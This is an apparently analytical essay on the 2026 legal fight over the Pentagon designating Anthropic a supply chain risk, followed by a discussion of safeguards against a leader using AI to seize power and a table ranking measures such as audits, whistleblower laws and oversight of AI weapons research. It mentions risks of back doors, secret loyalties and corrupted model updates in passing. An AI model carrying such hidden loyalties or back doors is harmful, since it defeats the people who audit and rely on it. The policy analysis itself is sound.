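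On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defense, gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. He was threatening to treat the company both as a danger to national security and as essential to it. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it. He formally designated the company a supply chain risk on 3 March.

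Hegseth relied on two statutes, which Anthropic had to challenge in different courts. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California ruled for the company on almost every claim. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, and had denied the company a fair process. The government's entire rationale was in a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, an under secretary. Two days after writing it, Michael emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Lin permanently barred the administration from enforcing the measures, as CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic* reported.

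Four weeks later, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, ruled two to one for the government on the other statute in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not for the company's views on regulation. The statute defines a supply chain risk as the risk that someone may "sabotage" a system, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" or "otherwise manipulate" it. Anthropic argued that this definition requires bad intent, but the majority held that it does not, because "manipulate" can simply mean to control something skilfully.

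Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read the law as aimed at deceptive acts by hostile actors, according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). CCIA is a trade association that supported Anthropic in the case. Henderson warned that, on the majority's reading, any contractor willing and able to enforce restrictions the Pentagon finds unreasonable becomes a supply chain risk.

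Because the two courts ruled on different statutes, the Pentagon could keep Claude out of its supply chain even though Lin had blocked the other designation and the wider ban. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

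The government has a stronger case than its four-page memorandum makes. An officer whose troops depend on a model has good reason to want to be sure it will work. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which supported the government in court, argues that a supplier able to withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even if it does not intend sabotage. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) wrote that a company may decline the government's business but cannot expect to become part of military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". Voters cannot remove a company's chief executive as they can a president. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon to call them for permission if it needed an exception during an operation. An Anthropic executive had also questioned how the military was using Claude in one operation,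 although Amodei later told the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

The evidence for an immediate danger was much weaker. Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic could not access, change or shut down Claude once the Pentagon had deployed it, and the government's lawyers argued instead that the company might supply a corrupted update. That risk is similar to the risk of a secret loyalty, and it applies to every AI supplier. A company that planned to betray the government would probably accept "all lawful uses" without complaint. The government's argument therefore supports auditing every supplier and buying from several, but gives little reason to single out the one that openly asked for limits.

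The dispute also shows the limits of contract terms as a safeguard. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce its two restrictions and could not see how the Pentagon used Claude, so it might never have learned of a violation. The Pentagon didn't need to remove the restrictions from the contract, because it could replace Anthropic. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers who "would never hold any veto power" over his department. Having several suppliers makes a secret loyalty less dangerous, but it also lets a government choose the company that asks for the fewest limits.

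Refusing was also expensive. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. In its petition for rehearing, the company argued that the appeals ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Other companies may decide not to ask for such terms.

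Congress could solve much of this by writing limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons into every military AI contract. The Pentagon could no longer avoid those limits by changing suppliers, and no company would have to risk its business to defend them. This would also answer Thayer's complaint, because elected legislators would set the terms. Anthropic's refusal at least made the disagreement public while Congress could still act on it.

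### A leader determined to remove the safeguards

Forethought gives several reasons to adopt these safeguards even though a powerful leader might remove many of them before seizing power, for example by repealing a law on AI audits. Some safeguards are beyond any one person's power to remove, such as government oversight of companies and terms of service that a developer enforces technically. Others become harder to remove if they work efficiently and people understand why they exist. And some leaders might consider seizing power only if they saw a clear opportunity.

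The first reason is weaker than it looks. A president can now dismiss the heads of most agencies that would provide oversight, and the Pentagon showed that it could drop a supplier whose terms it disliked. Technical enforcement would have given Anthropic's restrictions more force, but it would also have strengthened the government's claim that the company could interfere with military operations.

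No-regret measures are more likely to last because people who never think about coups have their own reasons to defend them. Companies that lose contracts to dishonest competitors benefit from whistleblower laws, and banks want the AI they buy to be free of back doors. This support doesn't guarantee that a safeguard will survive, though. Inspectors general had found plenty of waste and fraud, but a president still dismissed 17 of them in one evening.

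The argument about opportunity applies best to leaders who would not have gone looking for one. Hugo Chávez had led a failed coup before he won an election, and a missing whistleblower law did not tempt him into it. Against someone like that, safeguards mainly delay the leader and make preparations visible. Suppose a leader has to remove four safeguards, and each removal has an independent 20% chance of provoking enough resistance to stop the plan. The leader would succeed about 41% of the time. But a party that controlled both chambers could repeal all four in one bill, and if that bill had the same 20% chance of failure, the leader would succeed 80% of the time. Safeguards that depend on different institutions, such as courts, company boards and state governments, are harder to remove all at once.

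Forethought also argues that even the most powerful leaders should want these protections while they still don't know who would win a struggle for control, which is another reason to act soon.

### Sorting the measures

The following table reflects a judgment about the United States in late 2026, and better evidence could move some measures between groups. The ordinary benefits of the no-regret measures are probably enough to justify them. Those worth a modest price have some ordinary benefits, but the case for them depends partly on a small chance of a power grab. The rest would cost too much or do too little until a particular technology exists, so Congress could write them now with a trigger set early enough to leave time to respond. Forethought's proposal for oversight of AI weapons research already works this way, since it would apply once the technology became powerful enough.

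| Group | Measure | Benefit without the threat | Whom it limits | Could one leader remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-regret | Whistleblower protection | Exposes fraud and unsafe products | Officials and executives | No, but a president can weaken enforcement |
| No-regret | Law-following AI for civilian agencies | Fewer unlawful decisions | The executive branch | Not if a statute requires it and outsiders test it |
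| No-regret | Ban on partisan use of government AI | Equal treatment of citizens | The incumbent | Not if it is in a statute |
| No-regret | Disclosure of civilian agents' instructions | People can find and challenge errors | The incumbent | Partly, by classifying them |
| No-regret | Several suppliers for general-purpose systems | Lower prices and fewer interruptions | Suppliers | Yes, unless procurement law requires it |
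| Modest price | Compulsory audits of company and government models | Finds foreign back doors and accidental faults | Executives and the incumbent | Not if the auditors are independent |
| Modest price | Security that binds senior executives | Less theft and sabotage | Executives | Yes, unless an outside body must agree |
| Modest price | Several suppliers for military systems | Protection if one supplier fails | Suppliers | Yes, unless procurement law requires it |
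| Modest price | Two officials approve domestic use of military AI | Fewer accidents | The incumbent | Not if it is in a statute |
| Modest price | The same legal limits in every military AI contract | Clear terms for suppliers | The incumbent | Not if they are in a statute |
| Trigger | Numerical cap on command, once units can fight without soldiers | Limits damage from hacking or recklessness | Commanders and the incumbent | Not if it is in a statute |
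| Trigger | Agents that report unlawful orders, once exercises show few false alarms | Exposes ordinary misconduct | Officials | Yes, unless outsiders check the agents |
| Trigger | Outside oversight of AI weapons research, once AI can do most of the design | Fewer dangerous projects | Executives and the military | Not if it reports to Congress |
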